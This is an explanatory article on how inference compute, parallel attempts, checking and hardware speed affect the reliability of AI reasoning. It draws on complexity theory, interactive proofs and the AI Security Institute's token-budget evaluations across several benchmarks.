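# Whether More Compute or Faster Thinking Makes AI Reasoning and Checking More Reliable

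## What more compute and more speed mean for an AI system

Inference compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation a trained AI model uses while it works on a task. It is distinct from training compute, which is used beforehand to build the model. Since 2024, developers have increasingly sought better answers by raising inference compute. They have a model write out more reasoning before it answers, attempt a problem many times, or check the result. People often use "more compute" to describe all of these methods as well as larger models and faster chips, but the effects on accuracy differ a good deal, and faster hardware alone has none.

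### How a language model produces an answer

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text. A token is a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of one. The network uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris". The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 runs, which form a serial computation, meaning that each step needs the result of the one before. The draw is partly random, so asking the same question again can produce a different answer.

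Each run does roughly the same amount of arithmetic whether the question is easy or hard, so a model that must give the product of 47 and 68 immediately can do very little computation to find it. If it first writes that 47 × 60 is 2,820 and that 47 × 8 is 376, later runs can use those results and only have to add them. Researchers call such intermediate text a chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write a long chain of thought before its final answer, often with false starts and returns to earlier steps. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, made reasoning models widely known.

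When researchers say a reasoning model "thinks longer", they mean it writes more tokens. They usually set a token budget, the most tokens a model may use on one task. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, allowed 131,072 tokens for one answer to a competition mathematics problem, about as much text as a novel.

Training sets the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. A developer pays for training once, while inference costs recur with every question. Test-time scaling, as *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) defines it, adds inference compute to improve output without changing the weights. The model therefore does not carry what it works out on one task over to the next unless the developer trains it on the results. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*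 (Ord, 2025) distinguishes this use of inference compute, within a laboratory's own training programme, from its use to improve answers for customers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from extra inference compute and from post-training, the further training that follows initial training. Earlier gains came largely from larger models, more data and more computing power in the initial training.

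### Five kinds of extra compute

The most direct way to use more compute on a question is to let one chain of thought run longer. Later steps can build on earlier ones, and the model may correct its mistakes along the way, but an early mistake can also carry through everything that follows. The model generates the chain serially, so on the same hardware a chain twice as long takes about twice as long to generate.

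A model can also answer the same question several times independently. This is parallel computation, in which steps can run at the same time because none needs another's result, so 50 attempts on 50 machines take little longer than one. The system then needs a way to choose among the 50 answers.

A system can also check one answer several times without generating new ones. A model or a program examines the finished work repeatedly, and a rule such as majority vote combines the verdicts. One longer check is a different method, and it worked much better in *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test in which models look for mistakes in the individual steps of mathematical solutions. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20B scored 59.69 at its low reasoning setting and 70.93 at its high one, while combining many quick judgments made at the low setting had little effect. The researchers suggest that because the steps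 of a solution depend on one another, a checker gains more from spending time on each step than from making many quick judgments.

Faster hardware raises the number of tokens per second and leaves the tokens themselves alone.

Using a larger or better-trained model changes how every token is predicted. A larger network does more arithmetic per token, while a better-trained one of the same size can improve without more computation per token. Developers can make up for some training compute with more inference compute, but at a poor rate. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, estimates that a tenfold cut in training compute requires about 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude). Extra inference compute helps smaller models close more of the gap on easy tasks than on long,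 hard ones.

Using a stronger model once can be cheaper and more accurate than giving a weaker one extra attempts, but which model does better depends on the task. On 60 competition mathematics problems, Yang and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a low-cost model, solved 77% when it answered once, at about 5 cents a problem, and 87% when it wrote three answers and then picked one, at about 18 cents. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, solved 95% in one attempt for about 10 cents. On 100 programming problems, Flash did better, solving 99 in single attempts while Opus solved 93.

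Researchers usually classify test-time scaling by how the extra computation is arranged. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) lists parallel scaling, sequential scaling and internal scaling, in which the model adjusts how much it writes to the difficulty of the task. *VerilogMonkey* (2025), on the automatic writing of code for chip design, adds hybrids of parallel and sequential scaling. These schemes leave out hardware speed and tend to treat checking as part of choosing among attempts. Hardware speed and checking need separate treatment when assessing how reliable checking is.

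### What speed changes

Thinking speed is the number of serial steps a system completes per second of clock time. A model that writes 100 tokens a second produces 360,000 tokens in an hour, while one that writes 2,000 tokens a second produces 7.2 million.

Suppose that a problem takes this model a chain of 360,000 tokens, which the slow machine writes in an hour and the fast one in three minutes. With the same weights and the same random draws, both machines write identical text, including any mistakes. Accuracy can improve only through what the system does in the 57 minutes saved. It might write 19 more attempts of the same length, check the first answer, or continue the original chain. Each of these is one of the other kinds of extra compute, with its own returns. Extra computation also explains why the fast machine does better when the answer is due in ten minutes, since the slow one has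 to stop after 60,000 tokens and never reaches the later steps.

A twentyfold gain in speed also does not translate directly into a chain twenty times as long. Every model has a context window, the most text it can take in at once. The windows of the five low-cost models that Yang and colleagues tested ranged from 131,072 tokens to one million, so a chain of 7.2 million tokens would be about seven times the size of even the largest. A system that runs for that long has to summarize or discard its earlier work, and may lose something it needs.

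Figures for tokens per second can also be misleading, because they sometimes describe a whole data centre. A company that serves 1,000 users at 100 tokens a second each produces 100,000 tokens a second in total, but that total measures parallel capacity, and each chain of thought still runs at 100 tokens a second.

### Producing an answer and checking one

Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions, but checking the claim that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. Many tasks are similar, in that producing an answer requires a search and checking it only requires testing the result. This is not true of every task. A reader checking a long argument in prose, for example, may have to redo most of the reasoning.

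A verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate answer. It can be a second model, a vote among attempts, a suite of software tests or a proof checker, a program that checks each step of a formal proof. In self-verification, a model judges its own answer. An outside check is a test whose result does not depend on a model's judgment, such as running code or doing an experiment.

Coverage is the chance that at least one of several attempts is correct, whether or not anyone can tell which. Researchers write it pass@k for k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest, then

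coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 20% chance of being correct, five independent attempts give a coverage of 67%, meaning a 67% chance that at least one is correct. The user receives a single answer, and the chance that it is correct is coverage multiplied by the chance of choosing a correct answer when there is one. If the system chooses correctly three times in four, the result is 50%. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of selection by applying different rules to the same stored programs in 500 cases. When the model itself judged the candidates, 376 final submissions were correct, compared with 453 when the system kept the program that passed the most of the problem's published examples. Much of the difference arose because the judging stage often returned no usable choice, and keeping an available program in those cases recovered 61 submissions.

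Two rates describe how well a verifier works. Suppose that a model makes 100 attempts at one problem, of which 10 are correct, and that a verifier accepts 9 of the correct answers and 18 of the 90 wrong ones. Its true-positive rate, the share of correct answers that it accepts, is 90%. Its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts, is 20%. Those figures sound respectable, yet only 9 of the 27 accepted answers are right. A system that keeps trying until the verifier accepts something will end with a correct answer one time in three, however many attempts it may make. This limit is the precision ceiling, and in general it equals

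p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR),

where p is again the success rate of a single attempt and TPR and FPR are the two rates. Cutting the false-positive rate from 20% to 2% would lift the ceiling from 33% to 83%. Additional attempts would leave it where it is.

This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent. If three independent checks each pass a wrong answer 20% of the time, all three pass it in 0.8% of cases. If all three miss the same errors, the figure stays at 20%. Correlated errors are mistakes that several attempts or checks tend to make together. Copies of one model are prone to them because they have the same weights and training.

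### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Well before reasoning models existed, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguished three ways in which an intellect could greatly outperform the best human minds. A speed superintelligence can do "all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". Bostrom's simplest example is an emulation of a human brain on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter", in roughly the way that humans are smarter than chimpanzees.

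Bostrom argued that each of the three forms could eventually build the other two, so all three could do the same things in the long run, but they differ in what they can do directly. Speed helps with tasks that have many steps that must be done in order, while having many workers helps with tasks that divide into parts they can pursue and verify independently. He suspected that loosely organized collectives could not solve problems that have many interdependencies and lack "independently verifiable solution steps".

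*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on this chapter, illustrates the contrast with an internet search for a fact. A person working at ten times normal speed finds the fact ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one. The post also argues that a comparable fast mind could do anything a collective could do, at least as well, except possibly where a group benefits from its variety of knowledge and approaches.

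Faster hardware corresponds to Bostrom's speed intelligence, parallel attempts and repeated checks correspond to collective intelligence, and a larger or better-trained model corresponds to quality intelligence. The match is loose in two places. First, Bostrom's fast mind is a human mind, and his example assumes it would use a subjective millennium productively, but whether a language model makes good use of a very long chain of thought has to be measured. Second, the members of Bostrom's collectives differ from one another, as people do, whereas fifty attempts by one model all come from the same network.

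### The question in testable form

An experimenter can vary each kind of extra compute while holding the others fixed, by changing the tokens per chain, the number of attempts, the number of checks, the tokens per second, or the size or training of the model. They can then plot the share of wrong answers, or of wrong verdicts when the task is checking, against the quantity they changed. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), argues for reporting such curves instead of single scores. If accuracy is still rising when a test stops, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

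On cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size takes twice as many extra tokens as the last. The gain from parallel attempts depends on how hard the problem is. An even chance of at least one correct answer takes about 700 independent attempts if the success rate is one in a thousand, and about 700,000 if it is one in a million. This is why, as *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes, parallel methods plateau under practical budgets once the easy problems are solved. An imperfect verifier's precision ceiling applies even with an unlimited budget. Faster hardware is predicted to have no effect on the success rate when the number of tokens stays fixed.

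A curve can also turn upward, with more computation producing more errors. Yang and colleagues give a simple account of this for revision, in which a model criticizes its first answer and may then rewrite it. If a share p of first answers is correct, revision repairs a fraction r of the wrong ones and spoils a fraction d of the right ones, then accuracy changes by

(1 − p)r − pd.

If a model starts at 80% accuracy and repairs 30% of its wrong answers, it gains two percentage points overall if it spoils 5% of its right answers, and loses two if it spoils 10%. A model with better first answers has fewer mistakes to repair and more right answers to spoil.

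For each kind of compute, the two things to measure are how quickly errors fall as compute grows and where they stop falling.

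## Which problems need steps in sequence, and which answers can be checked quickly

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, such as time, memory and number of processors. Its results show the limits on what a language model can compute in one run and how far writing out intermediate steps extends those limits. They also explain why checking finished work can take much less time than producing it.

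### Depth and size

Theorists describe parallel computation with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is. A NOT gate reverses its input, and a majority gate outputs 1 if more of its inputs are 1 than 0. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that with one processor for every gate, a circuit finishes in a time proportional to its depth. Adding more processors does not shorten that time.

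A shallow circuit can solve any problem if it is large enough, because it can hold a table with the right answer for every possible input. For an input of n bits, the table needs 2^n entries, which at 300 bits is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Theorists therefore usually restrict circuits to polynomial size, meaning the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

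TC0 is the class of yes-or-no problems that polynomial-size circuits of constant depth can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. Constant depth means that the number of layers stays the same however long the input is. These circuits can count, sort and multiply long numbers.

The larger class TC lets circuit depth grow slowly, as a power of the logarithm of n. Suppose someone shuffles five cups a million times and lists every shuffle. Two successive shuffles combine into one, so half a million processors can halve the list in one round, and 20 rounds reduce it to a single shuffle that gives the final positions. Tracking the cups is therefore in TC, and theorists believe it is outside TC0.

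P, which contains both, is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of sequential steps.

### One pass through a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers, networks that process all their input tokens at once through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, every token's representation takes in a weighted average of information from other tokens. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the proofs that a single pass of such a network can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proofs replace each layer with a small circuit, which can average n numbers using a constant depth of majority gates. The number of layers does not grow with the input, so the whole circuit also has constant depth. The standard version assumes the network stores each number in about log n bits. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024)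 extends the result to far higher precision than any real system uses.

The limit applies to any setting of the weights, and a trained model may be able to do much less than the limit allows. For example, multiplication is in TC0, so a suitable network could multiply long numbers in one pass, but a trained model may fail to. A constant depth can also be large. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on the depth of one pass in Google's Gemma 3 models, counting each arithmetic operation on two numbers as one step. The bound is 4,490 for the model with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high because most of the added arithmetic runs in parallel.

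*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) suggests that the limit may apply to any design that developers can train at scale. Training on very large amounts of text seems to require parallel processing, and a network that processes everything in parallel is poorly suited to long chains of dependent steps.

### What written steps add

Each token in a chain of thought adds one more sequential pass through the model. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows how the number of these steps affects which problems a transformer can solve. If the number of steps grows only logarithmically with input length, the model gains little. Linear growth helps more on sequential problems, and with polynomial growth transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

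In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a formal model of a computer that moves a read-write head along a tape of symbols. The transformer writes one token for each move, and this text serves as the machine's memory. To find the symbol under the head, the transformer adds up the past moves to get the head's position, finds the last time the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote then.

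How much a model gains from written steps depends on whether P is much larger than TC0. Theorists believe it is, but Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed the question as open in August 2026. Experimental results are consistent with that belief. On three tasks that theorists think are serial, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) found that transformers without written steps needed great depth or failed altogether.

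Extra tokens produce the gain only when each one depends on the last. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) studied a model that receives many blank tokens after the question. The blanks give it more room for parallel work, but even with a polynomial number of them, it can solve exactly the problems in TC0. Repeating some of the layers, called looping, raises this limit. If the number of repetitions grows with the logarithm of the input length, a model with padding can also solve problems such as graph connectivity, which means determining whether a path joins two points in a network.

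Looping may already be in commercial use. Fortune (2026) described reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a related method called recurrent depth, which leaves part of the reasoning unwritten. According to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that Astra seems able to solve hard competition mathematics problems "entirely in its head". The theory concerns how the required depth grows with problem size, so such a result would not contradict it. A competition problem has a fixed size, and a few thousand serial operations may be enough to solve it. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) found that the depth of one pass has also grown slowly in openly released models, and that developers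 have added serial computation mainly through longer written reasoning.

### Many short chains against one long one

If one short chain of thought cannot solve a problem, a vote among many short chains may not solve it either. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind for graph connectivity. One chain of polynomial length solves the problem, but a majority vote among polynomially many chains of constant length does barely better than guessing. Counting votes is a constant-depth operation, so the whole system stays within TC0. The proof assumes that some problems solvable with very little memory lie outside TC0, which is unproven but widely believed.

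A second result uses a simplified model of a chain of thought, in which each step can look up the neighbours of one point. The points form two separate strings, each 100 links long, and their labels are scrambled. The task is to say which of two end points lies on the same string as a given starting point. A chain that makes 99 lookups always succeeds. One that makes 49 or fewer is right exactly half the time, and so is a vote among a million such chains. Real models need not follow the lookup model exactly, but Mirtaheri and colleagues also tested a small transformer and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on related graphs. Over some range of chain lengths, both models needed far more parallel attempts to reach the same accuracy when their chains were slightly shorter.

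### Rule 110 by hand

Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells holding 0s and 1s that all update at the same moment. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, states the rule in two parts: a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. All other cells keep their value. Starting from a single 1, with 0s beyond both edges, the first six updates are:

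```
row 0   0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1
row 1   0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1
row 2   0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1
row 3   0 0 0 0 1 1 0 1
row 4   0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1
row 5   0 0 1 1 0 0 0 1
row 6   0 1 1 1 0 0 1 1
```

Eight processors can fill in a row in one step, each taking one cell. A thousand processors would be no faster, because each row depends on the one before it.

A table of precomputed results offers a partial shortcut. After two updates, a cell depends on five cells of the original row, so a table with 32 entries allows a jump of two rows. A jump of ten rows depends on 21 cells and needs about two million entries, which is practical to store. It would reduce a million updates to 100,000 jumps, but the jumps would still have to be done in sequence. A jump of 100 rows would need about 3 × 10^60 entries, which is too many to store.

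Other rules that look just as serial have much better shortcuts. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. After two updates, its value depends only on the two cells two places away, by the same rule. After four updates, it depends on the cells four places away, and the pattern continues for every power of two. A single jump can therefore skip 1,024 rows, and at most 20 jumps cover a million. *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* describes a wider family of "quasi-linear" automata that can also be predicted quickly in parallel.

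Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, proved that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. A problem is P-complete if it is in P and a simple procedure can translate every other problem in P into it. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a given circuit on given inputs. A fast parallel method for predicting Rule 110, or for any other P-complete problem, would give one for every problem in P, and TC and P would be the same class.

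P-completeness still allows some parallel speedup. A depth that grows only like a power of the logarithm of the number of steps is very unlikely, but a parallel method might need only the square root of that number. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* studies this question for a simple model of particles that move and collide on a grid. Under a further unproven assumption, it proves that predicting t steps in parallel takes time that grows at least as fast as the square root of t. It also conjectures that no method is faster than simulating every step. If the square root were achievable, a million steps might shrink to about a thousand.

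### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) apply this theory to machine learning in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. They call a problem parallel if it is in TC and inherently serial if it is not, and they assume that TC is smaller than P. They hypothesize that progress in important areas such as reasoning, decision making and modelling physical systems requires more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computation.

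The support for the claim that some problems need steps in sequence varies by area. For cellular automata, there are proofs of P-completeness. In physics, the argument is that collisions between idealized billiard balls can carry out any computation, so a method that accurately predicts every mechanical system must be able to simulate a general computer. For decision making, Liu and colleagues construct problems in which any rule that a parallel algorithm can compute does arbitrarily badly in the worst case. This shows that such problems exist, but not how common they are.

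The case that mathematical questions are inherently serial rests mainly on their resemblance to the circuit value problem. In a school word problem, some quantities depend on earlier ones, much as gates in a circuit depend on earlier gates. The proposed rule of thumb is that a problem with this step-by-step structure is likely to be inherently serial. But the cellular automaton Rule 90 has the same structure and is easy to parallelize, so the resemblance is only suggestive. School problems also have only a handful of steps, while the theory applies to problems that grow without limit.

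Liu and colleagues also show that running a network many times does not always add useful serial depth. A diffusion model, the design behind many image generators, starts from random noise and refines it over many steps. They prove that a well-trained diffusion model built on a TC0 network can solve only problems in TC0, however many steps it takes, as long as its output does not grow with the problem size.

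They concede that their distinction would disappear if TC and P turned out to be equal. They also concede that their results concern the hardest cases of a problem, and a parallel method may handle most of the cases that occur in practice. A parallel method may also find an approximate answer when it can't find the exact one quickly. For example, an engineer can calculate the pressure of a gas without following any of its molecules. For problems harder than those in P, the main obstacle is usually that the amount of computation grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A search through 2^100 possibilities divides easily among machines, but it would still take far too long with a million of them.

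### Checking a written record

Liu and colleagues mention in a footnote that one could guess a whole sequence of states at random and check in parallel whether it is consistent. This is an impractical way to find the answer because the expected number of guesses grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. But if someone has already worked through the steps in order and written down the states, a checker can skip the guessing and run only the fast parallel check.

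The table above has 48 cells below the starting row, so 48 processors can each compare one cell with the three cells above it and finish all the tests in one step. A record of a million rows takes no longer if there is a processor for each cell. A mathematical proof can be checked in the same way if every line follows by a fixed rule from earlier lines. A checker can test line 900 before anyone has tested line 899 by assuming the earlier lines are correct, because the proof is valid only if every line passes.

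Checking the table is a TC0 problem, so by Merrill and Sabharwal's result, a single transformer pass with enough padding could in principle check a table of any size. If TC0 is smaller than P, no single pass could compute the last row of every such table from the first row.

This reduces the elapsed time, but the total amount of work stays about the same. The checker still has to apply the rule to every cell, because if one cell is wrong and every later row follows correctly from the mistake, only that cell fails its test. A checker that tested ten of the 48 cells at random would miss the error 79% of the time.

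A bare answer gives the checker far less information. If someone claims only that a certain cell in row one million is a 1, the checker has to repeat the computation. A chain of thought in ordinary prose is often in between, with some steps written out and others missing.

### Certificates

For some problems, checking an answer takes less total work, as well as less time, than finding one. Suppose we want to know whether some group of numbers from a list of 40 adds up to exactly one million. There are about a trillion possible groups, but confirming that a given group works takes at most 39 additions. Theorists call evidence like this group a certificate. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every case whose answer is "yes" has a certificate of polynomial length that can be checked in polynomial time, and no certificate passes when the answer is "no". Most theorists believe that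 NP is larger than P, which would mean that finding a certificate is sometimes much harder than checking one.

Under the definition, only "yes" answers must have short certificates. Showing that no group adds up to a million may require ruling out all trillion groups, and nobody knows whether every such claim has a short certificate. Graph connectivity has a milder form of the same asymmetry. Mirtaheri and colleagues note that a path proves that two points are connected, but no path can prove that they are not. A checker can still confirm that they are not connected by splitting all the points into two groups, with one of the pair in each, and verifying that no link crosses between the groups, but it has to look at every link.

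Many practical claims divide in a similar way. An input that crashes a program proves that the program has a bug, and anyone can check this by running the program on that input. The claim that a program has no bugs usually comes with no such evidence, and a long search that finds no bugs does not prove that there are none.

### Testing a stronger prover with random questions

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a checker questions a prover instead of only reading a written proof. The prover may be dishonest and may have unlimited computing power, while the checker has only polynomial time and a source of random numbers. An honest prover must be able to convince the checker of any true claim, and no prover may have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

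The main tool is the sum-check protocol, which tests a claim about the sum of a formula's values over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1. With 30 variables, there are about a billion settings. A two-variable example is g(x, y) = x + 2y + xy. Its four settings give 0, 1, 2 and 4, so the true sum is 7. Suppose the prover claims 8.

1. The checker asks for the total over y as a formula in x. The true formula is 3x + 2, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 7, so sending it would expose the false claim. The prover sends 4x + 2, whose values add up to 8.
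2. The checker picks a random value for x, say 10. The prover's formula gives 42, and the true one gives 32. The prover now has to defend 42.
3. The checker asks for g(10, y) as a formula in y. The true formula, 10 + 12y, has values that add up to 32. The prover sends 10 + 22y, whose values add up to 42.
4. The checker picks a random y, say 7, and calculates g(10, 7) = 94 directly. The prover's formula gives 164, so the checker rejects the claim.

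Each false formula here agrees with the true one at a single point. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a randomly chosen point almost always reveals the difference. With 30 variables, a degree of at most 3 in each, and random values from a range of about a billion, the checker accepts a false claim with a probability below one in ten million. The full protocol uses remainders after division by a large prime to keep the numbers from growing. The checker asks 30 questions and evaluates the formula once.

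Logical statements can take the same form. For variables that are 0 or 1, "A and B" is A × B and "not A" is 1 − A, so counting the cases that satisfy a logical formula becomes a sum. In 1990 Adi Shamir built on this to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs, and PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP, and also questions such as which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A checker with modest resources can therefore test answers that it could probably never work out on its own.

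The theorem on probabilistically checkable proofs gives a related result for written proofs. For any claim in NP, a prover can rewrite an ordinary certificate in a special code that makes a false claim produce errors throughout the proof. A checker can then read a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is, and catch a false claim at least half the time. The code makes these spot checks work. If an ordinary 1,000-line proof contains one mistake, a checker who reads ten random lines will miss it 99% of the time.

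### What these guarantees require

All of these results apply only to precise claims, meaning claims that rules can settle as true or false. "This list contains a group of numbers that adds up to a million" is precise, but "this summary is fair" and "this drug is safe enough to approve" are not, because people can agree on every fact and still disagree about what "fair" or "safe enough" means. Someone can replace such a claim with a precise one, such as "fewer than 2% of patients in the trial had a serious reaction", but a proof then covers only the replacement. A proof checker such as Lean has the same limitation, since it confirms the statement someone typed in, which may not be the one they meant.

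They also need a sound procedure, one that limits the false-positive rate for every false claim and every prover. The sum-check protocol has such a limit, which makes a large difference to repeated attempts. If one candidate in a thousand is correct, a checker that accepts every correct candidate and one in ten million wrong ones has a precision ceiling of 99.99%. Nobody can derive such a limit for a language model that reads an argument and judges each step. Researchers can measure how often the model accepts wrong steps on a test set, but the rate may be much higher on another model's arguments. Asking the judge many random questions doesn't turn its opinion into an interactive proof either. Repetition reduces the error in interactive proofs because each round uses fresh randomness and has a proven chance of catching a false claim, whatever the prover does.

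IP = PSPACE guarantees that a sufficiently powerful prover could answer the checker's questions, but for the hardest problems in PSPACE such a prover may need an impractical amount of time. Current language models also do not normally give answers in a form that these protocols can test. For example, a model that recommends a bridge design gives its reasons in prose, and some of them depend on soil measurements. A checker might confirm every calculation, but the conclusion may still be wrong if the measurements are wrong, and finding that error requires another visit to the site.

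## What a larger thinking budget buys

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) included the first widely discussed chart of accuracy against thinking time. It plotted o1's accuracy on the AIME, a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians, against inference compute. Accuracy rises steadily across the chart, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the compute by about the same factor. Returns therefore diminish, as AISI also found on cybersecurity tasks. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* argued that much of the excitement about o1 came from misreading the results.

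On the 2024 AIME, the older model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. A vote among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and a learned scoring function that ranked 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. The last two scores reflect both long chains of thought and a method of choosing among many answers.

In early 2025, researchers from Stanford and other institutions directly controlled the length of the chain of thought in a model called s1-32B, using a method called budget forcing. If the model reaches its limit, the software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model has to answer. If the model produces that marker early, the software replaces it with the word "Wait", which often leads the model to recheck its work. Accuracy on competition mathematics rose as the reasoning grew from about 500 tokens to about 8,000.

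Forcing a model to continue after it has finished adds much less. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Adding one "Wait" moved its AIME score from 44.9% to 45.6%, a difference within the margin of error.

### How the AI Security Institute tested larger budgets

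By 2026 researchers were mostly testing agents, which are models that repeatedly write, run commands and read the results. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave such agents budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per task. They tested three Anthropic models (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026.

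These budgets count the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes. An agent that calls the model 250 times and rereads 60,000 tokens of history each time uses 15 million tokens, even if it writes very little. The budgets therefore do not measure the length of a single chain of thought, which was limited to 16,000 tokens per call.

The main experiment used five benchmarks:

- FrontierMath, with 12 expert-level mathematics problems
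- Humanity's Last Exam, with 100 specialist questions from many fields
- TerminalBench, with 86 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands
- SWE-Bench Pro, with 100 changes to real software projects
- HealthBench, with 100 difficult medical conversations, which a model grades against criteria written by physicians

McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam because an agent with many tries could find the answer by guessing. They also reused earlier results from two cybersecurity tests, with budgets of up to 50 million and 100 million tokens.

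Runs this long exceed the models' context windows. When the working text passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced earlier parts with a summary that the model wrote, a technique called context compaction. An agent could also submit up to 999 answers to the same task. After each answer, the software prompted it to refine that answer or try a different approach. The run ended if three or more answers in a row meant the same thing.

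Each model ran each task five times under each of two conditions. In one, the software replied to every submission with "Your answer has been saved", whether the answer was right or wrong. In the other, the software reported whether the answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct answer. On HealthBench, it reported a partial score instead.

### Gains by benchmark

For each benchmark, the table compares the highest thinking budget in common use with the largest that McFadyen and colleagues tested. The gains are averages over the six models and both feedback conditions, and the ± figures show the spread. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget, which puts the benchmarks on a common scale.

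| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

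The gain on TerminalBench was small mostly because the budget increased only slightly. All six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, the usual budget already provides nearly all of the benefit. AISI reports that going from one million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, a budget 625 times as large made almost no difference. Its questions may depend mainly on medical knowledge that a model either has or lacks, but McFadyen and colleagues also mention the grading and their own test software as possible causes.

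The FrontierMath figure is the least certain. It is based on only 12 problems, each worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is fewer than two extra problems. The newer models may also have seen some of these public problems in training.

For reliability, the share of failures removed is often more informative than the percentage points gained. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, notes that raising a success rate from 95% to 100% can be far more valuable than raising it from 40% to 45%. It describes a scale on which each tenfold reduction in the error rate, such as going from 90% to 99% success, counts as one step. By this standard, the gains from more tokens are modest. On FrontierMath, ten times the tokens removed roughly a quarter of the failures, cutting the average failure rate from about 49% to 37.5%. On Humanity's Last Exam, 78 times the tokens removed about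 a sixth.

In cybersecurity, all ten models tested on the set of 71 short challenges were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. About 8% of AISI's tasks of this kind were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. But *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that doubling the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens barely improved one unnamed model's performance on Cybench, another set of hacking challenges.

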